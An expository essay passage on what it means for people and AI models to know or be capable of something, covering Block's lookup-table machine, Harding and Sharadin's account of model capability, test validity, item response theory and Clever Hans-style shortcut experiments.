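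Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, changed the story to remove the doubt about evidence. Their examinee, Kate, has studied the date many times and recited it to a friend a few hours earlier. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, she panics, cannot recall the answer and writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. The researchers gave the story to passers-by on a Wisconsin campus. They asked 30 people whether Kate knew the date, and 87% said yes. They asked another 30 whether she believed it, and only 37% said yes.

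Most of this large gap may come from the word "believe". When the researchers asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes, nearly as many as said that she knew. They suggest that some people took "think" to mean guess or suspect. It is just as plausible that people took "believe" to mean a conscious conviction, which Kate lacks. The researchers only wanted to show that Radford's judgement is not eccentric, and they succeeded.

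Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, argue that Kate does believe the date in the sense that matters for knowledge. A *dispositional* belief is one a person holds even when not thinking about it, as most people believe that Paris is in France while they are thinking about lunch. Stored information guided Kate's answer, and Rose and Schaffer think the best explanation is that she still believed the date, which seems right in her case. When they made this sense of "belief" explicit, people's answers fitted the traditional view that knowledge requires belief.

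Ambardekar still thinks that a different example can save Radford's conclusion. Saraswati's textbooks never state the year of Elizabeth's death. One mentions that Elizabeth died in the year that the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and another that Samuel de Champlain sailed there in 1603. Saraswati remembers the word "Père" on a statue of Champlain and works out that he is probably the "Father of New France", but she is cautious and suspends judgement. With a minute left, she writes "1603". Ambardekar holds that Saraswati's evidence is just sufficient for knowledge, although she has not formed the belief. The example works only if the evidence is strong enough for her to know the year and weak enough for her to withhold belief sensibly. A critic can reply that if she is right to wait for more evidence, she does not know yet.

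People's actions can fail to reveal what they know as easily as their confidence can. In another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's stories, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed and plans a detour. The next morning he is tapping his fingers to an album and drives straight past the turning he meant to take. Two-thirds of readers said Ben knew the bridge was closed, though an observer who had only seen him drive would conclude that nobody had told him.

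Whether Kate believes her answer matters much less to an examiner than to a philosopher, because Radford and his opponents can agree that she retained the date and answered from memory. An examiner who gave marks only for confident answers would wrongly conclude that she hadn't learned it.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

If Kate's answer counts as knowledge, that is because of something she had stored, which suggests that how a performance is produced matters. Gilbert Ryle distrusted this way of thinking. He held that a person's know-how is a disposition, a matter of what she would do in various circumstances. He compared it to the brittleness of glass, which is only the fact that glass breaks easily, not a hidden thing that causes it to break. Similarly, Ryle thought that when we ask whether someone's performance is intelligent, we are asking about her capacities and habits,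 not about the causes of what she did. On this view, anyone who knew how a person would respond in every situation would already know whether she had the skill.

In 1950, the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of their conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing admitted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but this didn't trouble him because he considered passing sufficient.

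Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence. He first sets aside tests that depend on a human judge, who may be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block then considers a stricter theory, that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a person might say. Because the theory requires only the capacity, people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still count as intelligent.

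He then describes a machine that has this capacity. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A team of programmers with unlimited time and money could therefore list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints the second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

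The machine replies sensibly to everything, so it is intelligent according to the theory. But Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because it only looks up what somebody else wrote. If he is right, the theory is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's argument allows a machine to be intelligent even though people programmed it. A machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children's intelligence is their own and not their parents'. In the table machine, by contrast, a programmer thought of each joke before the conversation started. Block also allows intelligent systems to work differently from humans. If Martians behaved like us but had quite different mechanisms, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims that a table is not intelligent,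 but does not claim to know what all intelligent systems have in common.

He also tells a story, which he reports is true, about a beginner, here called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. Each grandmaster seems to face a brilliant opponent because the two are really playing each other. Jones will always either draw both games or win one and lose the other, which is a remarkable result for a beginner but no evidence that he can play chess.

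Daniel Dennett proposed to rescue the theory by adding that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows explosively with the length of the task. Block points out that accepting this requirement means accepting his main claim, because the requirement restricts what goes on inside the system.

The table would be enormous. Block makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the size doesn't matter because the theory was a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim even if nobody could ever build it.

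This is a good answer, but it limits what the example proves. Block has shown that intelligent behaviour does not *entail* intelligence, but not that it is weak evidence of intelligence, and he accepts that people normally judge intelligence by what a system does. Storing only one reply to each remark would make the table smaller, but it would still grow by a factor of 10^15 each time the interrogator spoke. On Block's figures, a table with an entry for every atom in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, would run out at the interrogator's sixth remark. So when a system answers unpredictable questions sensibly for an hour, a complete table is not a serious explanation.

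Block suggests that a smaller version might still be possible. Real people get bored and misread questions, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a modest table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. This is a more realistic worry, since a small table is enough to fool an interrogator who asks predictable questions. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how freely the interrogator can choose her questions and how long she keeps asking them.

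### Whether success can be no evidence at all

Some critics of artificial intelligence seem to go further than Block and hold that we can learn nothing about a machine's mind from its success on a test alone. Their worry is reasonable, since people credited even Weizenbaum's program with understanding. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds in the work of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others a rule for avoiding this mistake. According to the rule, behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless we have a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. One such reason might be that the system has *symbol grounding*, a connection between its words and the things they refer to.

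Rushing argues that the rule has an absurd consequence. Let H be the claim that a system has the ability, E that it succeeds on the test, and A that it has the theoretical feature. He states the rule as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Success alone leaves the probability of the ability unchanged.
2. P(H | E and A) > P(H | A). If the feature is present, success makes the ability more likely.
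3. P(H | not-E and not-A) < P(H | not-A). If the feature is absent, failure makes the ability less likely.
4. P(H | E and A) > P(H | E). After a success, learning that the feature is present makes the ability more likely.

Together these imply that P(A | not-E) > P(A | E), so the feature is more likely to be present after a failure than after a success.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a system with the feature has a 0.8 probability of having the ability if it succeeds and 0.6 if it fails. Without the feature, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Success is therefore good news whether or not the feature is present. The only way to make success irrelevant overall is to suppose that the feature is more common among the systems that fail. If 25% of the successful systems have it and 75% of the failures do, the two groups come out equal:

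P(H | E) = (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.4) = 0.5

P(H | not-E) = (0.75 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.2) = 0.5

Nobody thinks failing to answer questions is a sign of symbol grounding. If it were, Rushing remarks, a rubbish bin's silence would be evidence that it has symbol grounding, and a student's good answers would be evidence that she lacks it.

The mathematics is sound, so a critic can keep the rule only if she is certain that the system lacks the feature and that the ability is impossible without it. Success would then not change her view, but only because she has ruled out being wrong about the theory. If she has any doubt, a success should make her a little more confident that the system has the ability.

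The critics may never have held the rule in this form. In the passage Rushing quotes, Bender and Koller recommend being "extra careful" in designing tests, which Rushing could accept. A critic may also claim that systems without the ability pass a particular test as often as systems that have it. That claim is about the test's false-alarm rate, and it could well be true.

Rushing also attacks a milder rule, that success is *very little* evidence without a theoretical reason. He argues that in most cases this leads to the same absurdity, or else to the view that sophisticated behaviour is common. This argument is less convincing, because the milder rule is coherent. Suppose a critic thinks that the feature is rare, with a probability of 2% after a success and 1% after a failure. If the system has the feature, the probability that it has the ability is 90% after a success and 30% after a failure.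 If it lacks the feature, the figures are 1% and 0.5%. The overall probability of the ability is then about 2.8% after a success and 0.8% after a failure. Success raises this probability by at most two percentage points and also makes the feature more likely, and nothing in the example requires success to be common. Still, the odds that the system has the ability are about three and a half times higher after a success than after a failure. The final probability is low because the critic began with strong doubts, which a series of varied successes could overcome.

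Rushing proposes listing the ways a system might have produced the behaviour, judging how likely each one is, and asking what each implies about the ability. If a system does something that a theory of cognition ruled out, that also counts against the theory. Rushing's method seems the right way to treat Block's machine. A complete table is possible in principle, but it is far too improbable to matter in a long conversation with an inventive questioner. Memorised answers are a serious possibility, though, on a short test of familiar questions.

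### Whether know-how is harder to fake

A questioner has to allow for memorised answers because words are easy to repeat, and one might expect practical skill to be harder to fake. Katherine Hawley made this argument in 2011. She wrote that you can refuse to teach me to ride a bicycle, but you can hardly mislead me about how to do it, since I will find out after falling off a few times. People can often recognise a successful performance before they can manage one themselves. Carter and Navarro illustrate her reasoning with lock-picking, since a client who knows nothing about locks can still see whether one opens. If someone tells the client a false story about a battle, however, nothing in the telling shows that it is false. Hawley allowed exceptions, and claimed only that in many cases there is less room for dishonesty in teaching a skill than in passing on a fact.

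Carter and Navarro state her view as the general thesis that faked knowledge-that is harder to detect than faked knowledge-how, other things being equal, and they reject it. They describe six characters who appear to have a skill they lack, including the lawyer with good diplomas and the therapist with the luxurious clinic. Some of the six deceive people deliberately, but a person can be a fake in this sense without intending to be.

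They sort the six by two distinctions. The first is between upstream and downstream indicators. An *upstream* indicator, such as a diploma, is a sign that someone acquired the skill, and a *downstream* indicator is a sign that she is exercising it. The second is between symptoms and criteria. A *symptom* is something that experience shows to accompany the skill. Good tennis players tend to be famous and highly ranked, but nobody plays better because of her ranking. A *criterion* is part of what having the skill consists in, as a strong serve is part of being good at tennis. Criteria are fallible too, since a good player may serve badly and a poor one may have an unusually good day.

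| Character | What people see | Sign of | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadie, a lawyer | Diplomas from renowned universities | Acquisition | Symptom |
| May, a martial arts instructor | Long training under masters, evident in his teaching | Acquisition | Criterion |
| Marion, a therapist | A luxurious clinic and technical vocabulary | Exercise | Symptom |
| Pat, a car salesperson | An outstanding sales record | Exercise | Criterion |
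| Vladimir, a chess player | Excellent tournament results | Exercise | Criterion |
| Milly, a child painter | Astonishingly mature paintings | Exercise | Criterion |

May studied his art for years and corrects his pupils' technique well, but he has never been able to perform it. Carter and Navarro count his training as a criterion because it is more closely connected to the practice than a diploma is. Calling it a criterion seems strained, since someone who acquired the skill without training would still have it.

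A *tell* is a further sign that undermines the original one. If a supposed tennis champion holds the racket the wrong way, her grip undermines the evidence of her trophies. Hawley in effect assumes that people who fake a skill will usually produce a tell as soon as they try to use it. Pat, Vladimir and Milly are the most difficult cases for her, because each has real successes.

To explain what they lack, Carter and Navarro borrow the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of competence. On this account, someone who knows how to do something has the underlying skill and will reliably succeed when she is in the right shape and the right situation.

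Pat lacks the right *situation*. She has worked only for prosperous companies whose excellent client lists made selling easy. An employer who sees her sales figures will assume she achieved them under ordinary conditions, and will discover the mistake when she has to find her own customers.

Vladimir lacks the right *shape*. Before every match he takes a banned drug, a fictional and very strong version of the stimulant Adderall. Without it he loses concentration and would finish near the bottom. Nobody but his trainer knows this, and no spectator could tell from his moves.

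Milly lacks the skill itself. Although she can talk fluently about the paintings' technique and influences, her parents did nearly all the work on most of them. The paintings are as good as they look, but they are evidence of what the family can do together.

A referee suggested that Pat does know how to sell cars to a rich list of established clients, that Vladimir knows how to play chess on the drug, and that Milly knows how to paint with her parents' help. Carter and Navarro agree, and reply that the three are impostors only because others credit them with the broader skill. This reply depends heavily on which conditions count as normal. A chess player who cannot see the board without glasses is not faking. Vladimir differs from her mainly because tournaments ban his drug, and it would be odd if a change in the rules could give him know-how overnight. Pat's case is more persuasive, because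 her next employer needs someone who can sell without that client list.

Carter and Navarro then consider an objection on behalf of the client. Knowledge-that also has upstream and downstream signs, so people can fake it in just as many ways, but the objector holds that tells are more common for know-how. A client can usually see that a job has gone badly even if she couldn't have done it herself, but she cannot judge a claim about a subject she doesn't know.

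They answer first that clients' experience is mixed. Anyone with a smartphone can quickly expose many false statements, but a householder may wait years to find out whether a boiler repair worked if the fault appears only under certain conditions. Sadie's clients may not recognise bad legal work when they see it, and may only infer it later from the results.

Their other answer is that even if clients can spot fake skill more easily, apprentices often can't. May's pupils could learn the art from his instructions without finding out that he cannot perform it. Someone who takes lessons from Vladimir can check his advice against chess manuals, but would need a drug test to discover what his tournament results depend on. Carter and Navarro conclude that it may be much harder to find out whether someone really has a skill than whether he knows a fact.

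The answer about clients is the better of the two. As with doctors, someone faking either a skill or knowledge of a fact is easy to expose when the result comes quickly and the client can see it. The answer about apprentices is weaker, because a pupil who wants to learn a martial art needs a good teacher, and May is one. Carter and Navarro admit that Vladimir's pupils might not care about the drug. Hawley claimed only that there is less room for deception in many cases, and six invented characters cannot show how common such cases are. The general thesis looks doubtful, but picking a lock is still a good example of a skill that is hard to fake.

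Even if the locksmith seems to have opened the lock, the client should be careful about what she concludes. If he brought the lock with him, he may have practised on it for weeks, and if he worked behind a closed door, someone else may have opened it. She can guard against both by buying a lock herself and watching him open it. If he succeeds in a bright workshop, she has good reason to think he can do it again there, but less reason to think he can do it at midnight in the rain, when she may need him.

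## What it means for an AI model to have a capability

Testers distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can reliably do under suitable conditions, from its *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. They need the distinction because a model can fail at a task it is capable of or succeed without having the general capability, just as a locksmith may fail to pick a lock in the dark despite knowing how, or open one only because he has practised on it for weeks. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not want to assume that a model has intentions.

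Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core of a language model, which takes a text, cut into short units called tokens, and gives every possible next token a score. They treat everything around this core as background conditions, including the wording of the question, the rule for choosing among high-scoring tokens, and any filter that blocks offensive answers.

### Three requirements

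Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who claims that he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky. The first requirement is therefore *reliability*. The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has almost no capabilities, even though with enough luck it could print any answer that a good model has given.

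In a dark room, Kevin might also misjudge vases that he could tell apart in daylight, but he would still have the skill. An account of capability must therefore distinguish having a capability from showing it, and allow that a model can have a capability but fail when the question is worded in certain ways.

On a simple analysis, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. This analysis meets both requirements. Harding and Sharadin think that most people who build and test models work with it, but reject it themselves because it counts coincidental success as evidence of capability. Kevin may have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he may be picking out the shabbiest vases, which happen to be the forgeries. Their third requirement is that an account should explain why such successes are not evidence of the capability, and should help examiners to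 find them.

A defender of the simple analysis could answer that Kevin isn't reliable, since he would fail on vases he has never seen. Harding and Sharadin partly agree. They allow that if he had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries, and that an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has memorised could safely employ him.

Their arithmetic example is harder to answer. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57, but nobody would conclude that it can add. One such exchange does not show reliable success, but a tester could get the right answer to every sum by writing it into the prompt and telling the model to repeat it. The wording of the prompt is a background condition, so the model would reliably give the right sum under some background conditions. The simple analysis therefore implies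 that any model that can copy text can do arithmetic, as well as any other task for which the tester has the answers.

### When a model counts as "trying"

Harding and Sharadin avoid this result by adding a condition. In slightly plainer words, their definition is that a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds in doing X. They call an output of this kind "trying", and offer a test for it. An output is directed at X if and only if:

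1. the model gives a different output when the input changes in a way that is relevant to X, and
2. the model gives the same output when the input changes in a way that is irrelevant to X.

If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to output 57 fails the first condition because it prints 57 for the new sum too. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second because it will probably print a different number. Neither condition requires a correct answer, so a model that always adds one too many meets both while getting every sum wrong, and it counts as trying and failing.

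The first condition is slightly too strict. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 gives a different question with the same answer, so a perfect adder would print 57 again and fail the test. The condition should cover only changes that alter the right answer, so the examiner has to know which changes do.

When a model succeeds, an examiner can apply this test without already knowing whether the model has the capability, so the test isn't circular in those cases. An examiner who sees a correct sum needs to know some arithmetic and think of other ways the model could have produced the answer. She then looks for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different outputs. To find out whether Kevin is judging by wear, she can hand him a forgery in perfect condition, without needing any prior opinion about his skill.

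A researcher may overlook an explanation, and Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone never settles which explanation is best. In translation, almost any change to the text matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. The test also cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, so Block's table of stored conversations would pass it. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin recommend examining the model's internal states.

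Failures are harder to interpret. Harding and Sharadin discard the outputs on which the model was not trying and count successes among the rest. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 sums right, and its answers to 65 of the other 70 change when the question is reworded. According to the test, it was not trying on those 65, so the examiner discards them and finds 30 successes in 35 attempts, or 86%. But the answers may be unstable because the model cannot add. To tell whether it was trying, the examiner needs some idea of what it can do, which is what she wanted to find out.

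Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when a model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions, but they do not say how many outputs an examiner may discard. As it stands, their test is much better at identifying undeserved successes than at explaining failures.

A model that never attempts a task raises a further difficulty. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly makes attempts rarer and leaves the capability in place. If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. We would then want to say that the model can no longer produce it, although it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a solution from the philosophy of human ability, requiring that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they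 measure availability by how probable the action is. This gives the right answer about hate speech, but it makes capability depend on what the model is likely to do, which they had wanted to treat as performance rather than capability.

### Why a test for people may not suit a model

All this assumes that the questions test the right capability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. If an examiner tests Kevin on Yuan dynasty vases alone, his score is evidence about his skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. Psychologists judge validity partly by whether a test looks suitable, and whether its results agree with those of other tests of the same capability and differ from those of tests of other capabilities. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives most weight to whether a test predicts later performance,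 since that is usually why people run tests.

A test may pass all these checks for one population and fail them for another. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores nothing because it cannot read, so the test misses the intelligence that dogs clearly have.

With language models, the greater worry is usually that a test will suggest a capability the model lacks. A young lawyer's bar examination result is some evidence of how well she will do things the examination doesn't test, such as calming a frightened client or noticing that a contract lacks a date. She learned to do these things during the same years of study and training in which she learned the law, and with the same memory and diligence, so people who pass can usually do much that isn't tested. A model can learn to answer the questions from textbooks and worked solutions without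 acquiring these other skills. The link between tested and untested skills depends on how people learn, and it may not hold for a system that learned in another way.

Exams also leave out whatever nearly every candidate can do. Bar exams don't test whether candidates can tell if "fit" or "rice" has more letters, because anyone who can pass the exam can do that. Burden asks what we should conclude about a chess computer that could beat a world champion and then lose to an amateur. Human champions hardly ever lose to amateurs after beating other champions, so nobody needs to check whether they would.

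A model may also have a skill but score badly on a test of it. For example, it may draft sound contracts but lose marks because the scoring program rejects the format of its answers. So neither a high mark nor a low one is enough to show whether a model has the practical skill.

### Capability as a hidden variable

Evaluators can learn more from a test by treating capability as a hidden quantity and inferring it from the pattern of successes and failures. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which studied AI agents that had to find a reward in a simulated arena. An agent that fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall may lack *object permanence*, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. But it may also forget which wall hides the reward, or be unable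 to steer round the wall.

Other tasks can narrow this down. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks that need only steering and 90% of tasks that need only memory. If the two abilities act independently, it should succeed on about 81% of tasks that need both. If it succeeds on only 20% once the reward is hidden, something else is reducing its success to about a quarter of the expected rate (0.2 / 0.81 ≈ 0.25), most likely a lack of object permanence.

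The full method compares each ability with the demand that a task makes on it. An S-shaped function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In a simplified form, for tasks with a visible reward:

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − distance of the reward) × σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

The researchers multiplied the probabilities because steering well does not help an agent that cannot see where to go. They also allowed for random noise, rewards that start behind the agent, and a preference for turning left or right. They then used Bayes' rule to infer each agent's abilities from its results.

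The method was applied to 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks. One agent, which succeeded on 54% of the tasks, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale that ends at 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. This estimate is imprecise, as one might expect from 69 tasks. Still, for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agent's average score did.

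Nobody knew the true abilities of these agents, so the researchers split into two teams for a second experiment. One team invented 30 agents with specified abilities and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. The other team had to infer the abilities from the results, and described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases. It failed to spot the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence by following rules such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also concluded that one agent lacked object permanence, when the agent did have it in tasks with cups but not in other tasks.

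The two mistakes have much the same cause. The method can compare only the explanations its designers built into it, and they had included neither the fraudsters' rules nor the type of task. For agents that the first team built entirely from features in the statistical model, the typical error in estimated object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents. An examiner who uses a hidden-variable estimate therefore still has to think of rival explanations, as she had to with Kevin.

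A tester who just reports the percentage of correct answers may seem to avoid such assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that she cannot, because every score presupposes a theory of capability. Reporting a percentage fits *classical test theory*, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. It treats every question as equally informative. *Item response theory*, which many adaptive examinations use, instead treats ability as a hidden quantity θ:

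P(correct answer to question i) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

Here bᵢ reflects how hard the question is, and aᵢ how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models with the same number of correct answers can then have different estimated abilities if one did better on the questions that separate candidates sharply. Other theories describe capability as a set of skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction. Such a theory allows for candidates who have both skills but slip, and for those who lack at least one but guess correctly.

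These theories were developed for people, and they treat errors as random. Jo and Wilson point out that a model's errors often depend systematically on the wording. They tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as spotting sarcasm or choosing the longer of two words. They asked each question in its original form and in 20 other versions that varied the wording and, where relevant, the order of the options. Average accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher or lower on the original questions than on the new versions. On questions about causes, the smaller of two Gemma models from Google did better with the original wording, and the larger did better across the new versions.

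Some of the variation may come from faulty questions. In one rephrasing that Jo and Wilson print as an example, "beer" has become "bear", so both options rhyme with "declare". If such errors were also in the test itself, the models had to answer some questions with two right answers. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were mostly below 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures are weak evidence of how much wording affects the best current ones.

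Jo and Wilson's main argument doesn't depend on the size of these effects, because different theories led to different conclusions from the same answers. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category. Item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on sarcasm, where the questions were easier. Two skill-based theories also led to different conclusions about the models' social reasoning. One could explain poor film recommendations only by weak social reasoning, while the other could explain them by a lack of general knowledge.

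Harding and Sharadin's account also conflicts with the theories Jo and Wilson tested. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions in which a model does best, provided it is trying, whereas Jo and Wilson define capability as an average over natural wordings. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with the best wording and 60% on average. A company that writes the prompts itself can count on nearly 90%, but a member of the public typing whatever comes to mind should expect about 60%. An examiner worried about misuse should look at the higher figure, since a determined user will search for the wording that works.

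### What would count as knowing a fact

Similar choices arise in deciding whether a model knows a fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining Knowledge* that researchers often credit a model with a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" and still complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". The paper turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into possible tests and tries some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals.

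| Definition of knowledge | What would count as evidence | Does the model know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | No |
| Justified true belief | High confidence, with a source in the training data or a sound derivation | Yes |
| A basic state that cannot be analysed further | The fact is in the model's store of knowledge | No useful test |
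| Belief from intellectual virtue | Signs that the model reached the answer by a process aimed only at truth | Not tested |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | High confidence in the fact and probably in its relevant consequences | Yes |

The model failed the test for true belief because it answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. This verdict is harsh, because the model may not have contradicted itself. People naturally read "mammals do not lay eggs" as a statement about typical mammals, just as "birds fly" is true despite penguins. The definition is also very demanding, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they know.

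Every definition in the table except the one that treats knowledge as basic requires belief, which Fierro and colleagues interpret as high confidence compared with the alternatives. Under those definitions, a model that retrieved a correct date but gave it little confidence would not know it. Some philosophers concluded the same about Radford's hesitant examinee.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire *tacit knowledge* in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a common internal cause produces the answers that fit the rule. A table of a million sums and a program that carries digits may print the same answers, but only the program has such a cause, so, as with Block's machine, correct answers alone don't establish tacit knowledge.

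Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11% thought that the language models of the time knew things and 54% thought they did not. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, at 34% and 31%. More of the computer scientists (55%) than the philosophers (24%) said that language models could know things in theory.

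Both groups liked the definition based on intellectual virtue best, although Fierro and colleagues regard testing it as an open problem. The definition based on correct predictions is closest to how researchers already test models, but 60% of the philosophers rejected it. They may well be right that it leaves out something essential to knowledge. Even so, someone who wants to rely on a model's answers about platypuses has good reason to check whether it also gets the consequences of those answers right, whether or not that counts as knowledge.

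## Experiments that change the test: success without the capability

A model that correctly answers a question about platypuses may be using what it has learned about animals, or it may be repeating a sentence from its training data. An examiner who suspects repetition can change the test so that it requires the same capability but can't be passed by repetition. If the model's success depended on repetition, its score will fall. Such experiments apply Harding and Sharadin's requirement that coincidental success should not count as evidence of a capability.

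The result can mislead if the change only partly blocks the route to success without the capability, or if it also makes the task harder. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had to deal with both problems when he tested the horse Clever Hans in Berlin more than a century ago.

### The horse that watched his questioner

In 1904, a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions by tapping his foot. He appeared to read, count, add, recognise musical notes and know the calendar, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed the horse could think. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he found out where the answers came from.

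Hans's questioners normally knew the answers to their questions, but Pfungst arranged trials in which they did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. For reading, an assistant showed Hans a card that nobody else could see. Pfungst compared these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
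|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a strange setting would have affected both. He also blocked the horse's view with large blinders. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials (6%) in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

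The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without noticing, and he stopped. Pfungst could make him stop at any number by making the movement on purpose. A questioner who didn't know the answer had no reason to move at the right moment, which explains why Hans tended to tap too many times in those trials, such as 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10.

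Earlier investigators had gone wrong because they had not fully blocked the cue. In 39 of 108 trials with smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse was right in 72% of these. Anyone who assumed that Hans had not seen the questioner in these uncertain trials would have concluded that he was right about half the time without the cue. Hans also got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answer. But his keeper was standing nearby and knew those dates, and when Pfungst asked about dates that the keeper could not work out, Hans failed.

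Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count. His trials strictly show only that Hans did not count to get his answers, since a horse that can always watch for a signal has no reason to learn arithmetic. They still refute von Osten's claim, because the only evidence that Hans could count was his right answers, and he stopped giving them when nobody could signal to him.

### Shortcuts in the wording

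A question can itself contain a cue, even when no person gives one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied four models that predict whether one sentence *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could work this out from the grammar, but it could also get the right answer by checking only whether every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

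Training did little to discourage the word-overlap rule. In the large public collection of sentence pairs used to train the models, 2,158 examples fitted the rule and only 261 contradicted it. The public test came from the same collection, so a model that relied on the rule could do well there too.

McCoy and colleagues therefore generated 30,000 new pairs in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. The rule gave the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT, one of the best models of its day, had scored 84% on the public test. On the new pairs, all four models were almost always right where the rule worked. Where the rule failed, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT was wrong on every pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the first sentence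 does not entail the second.

Scores so far below chance are much better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop. If the new sentences were just too hard for the model, it would get about half of them right. To get nearly all of them wrong, it must be consistently relying on a cue that points to the wrong answer.

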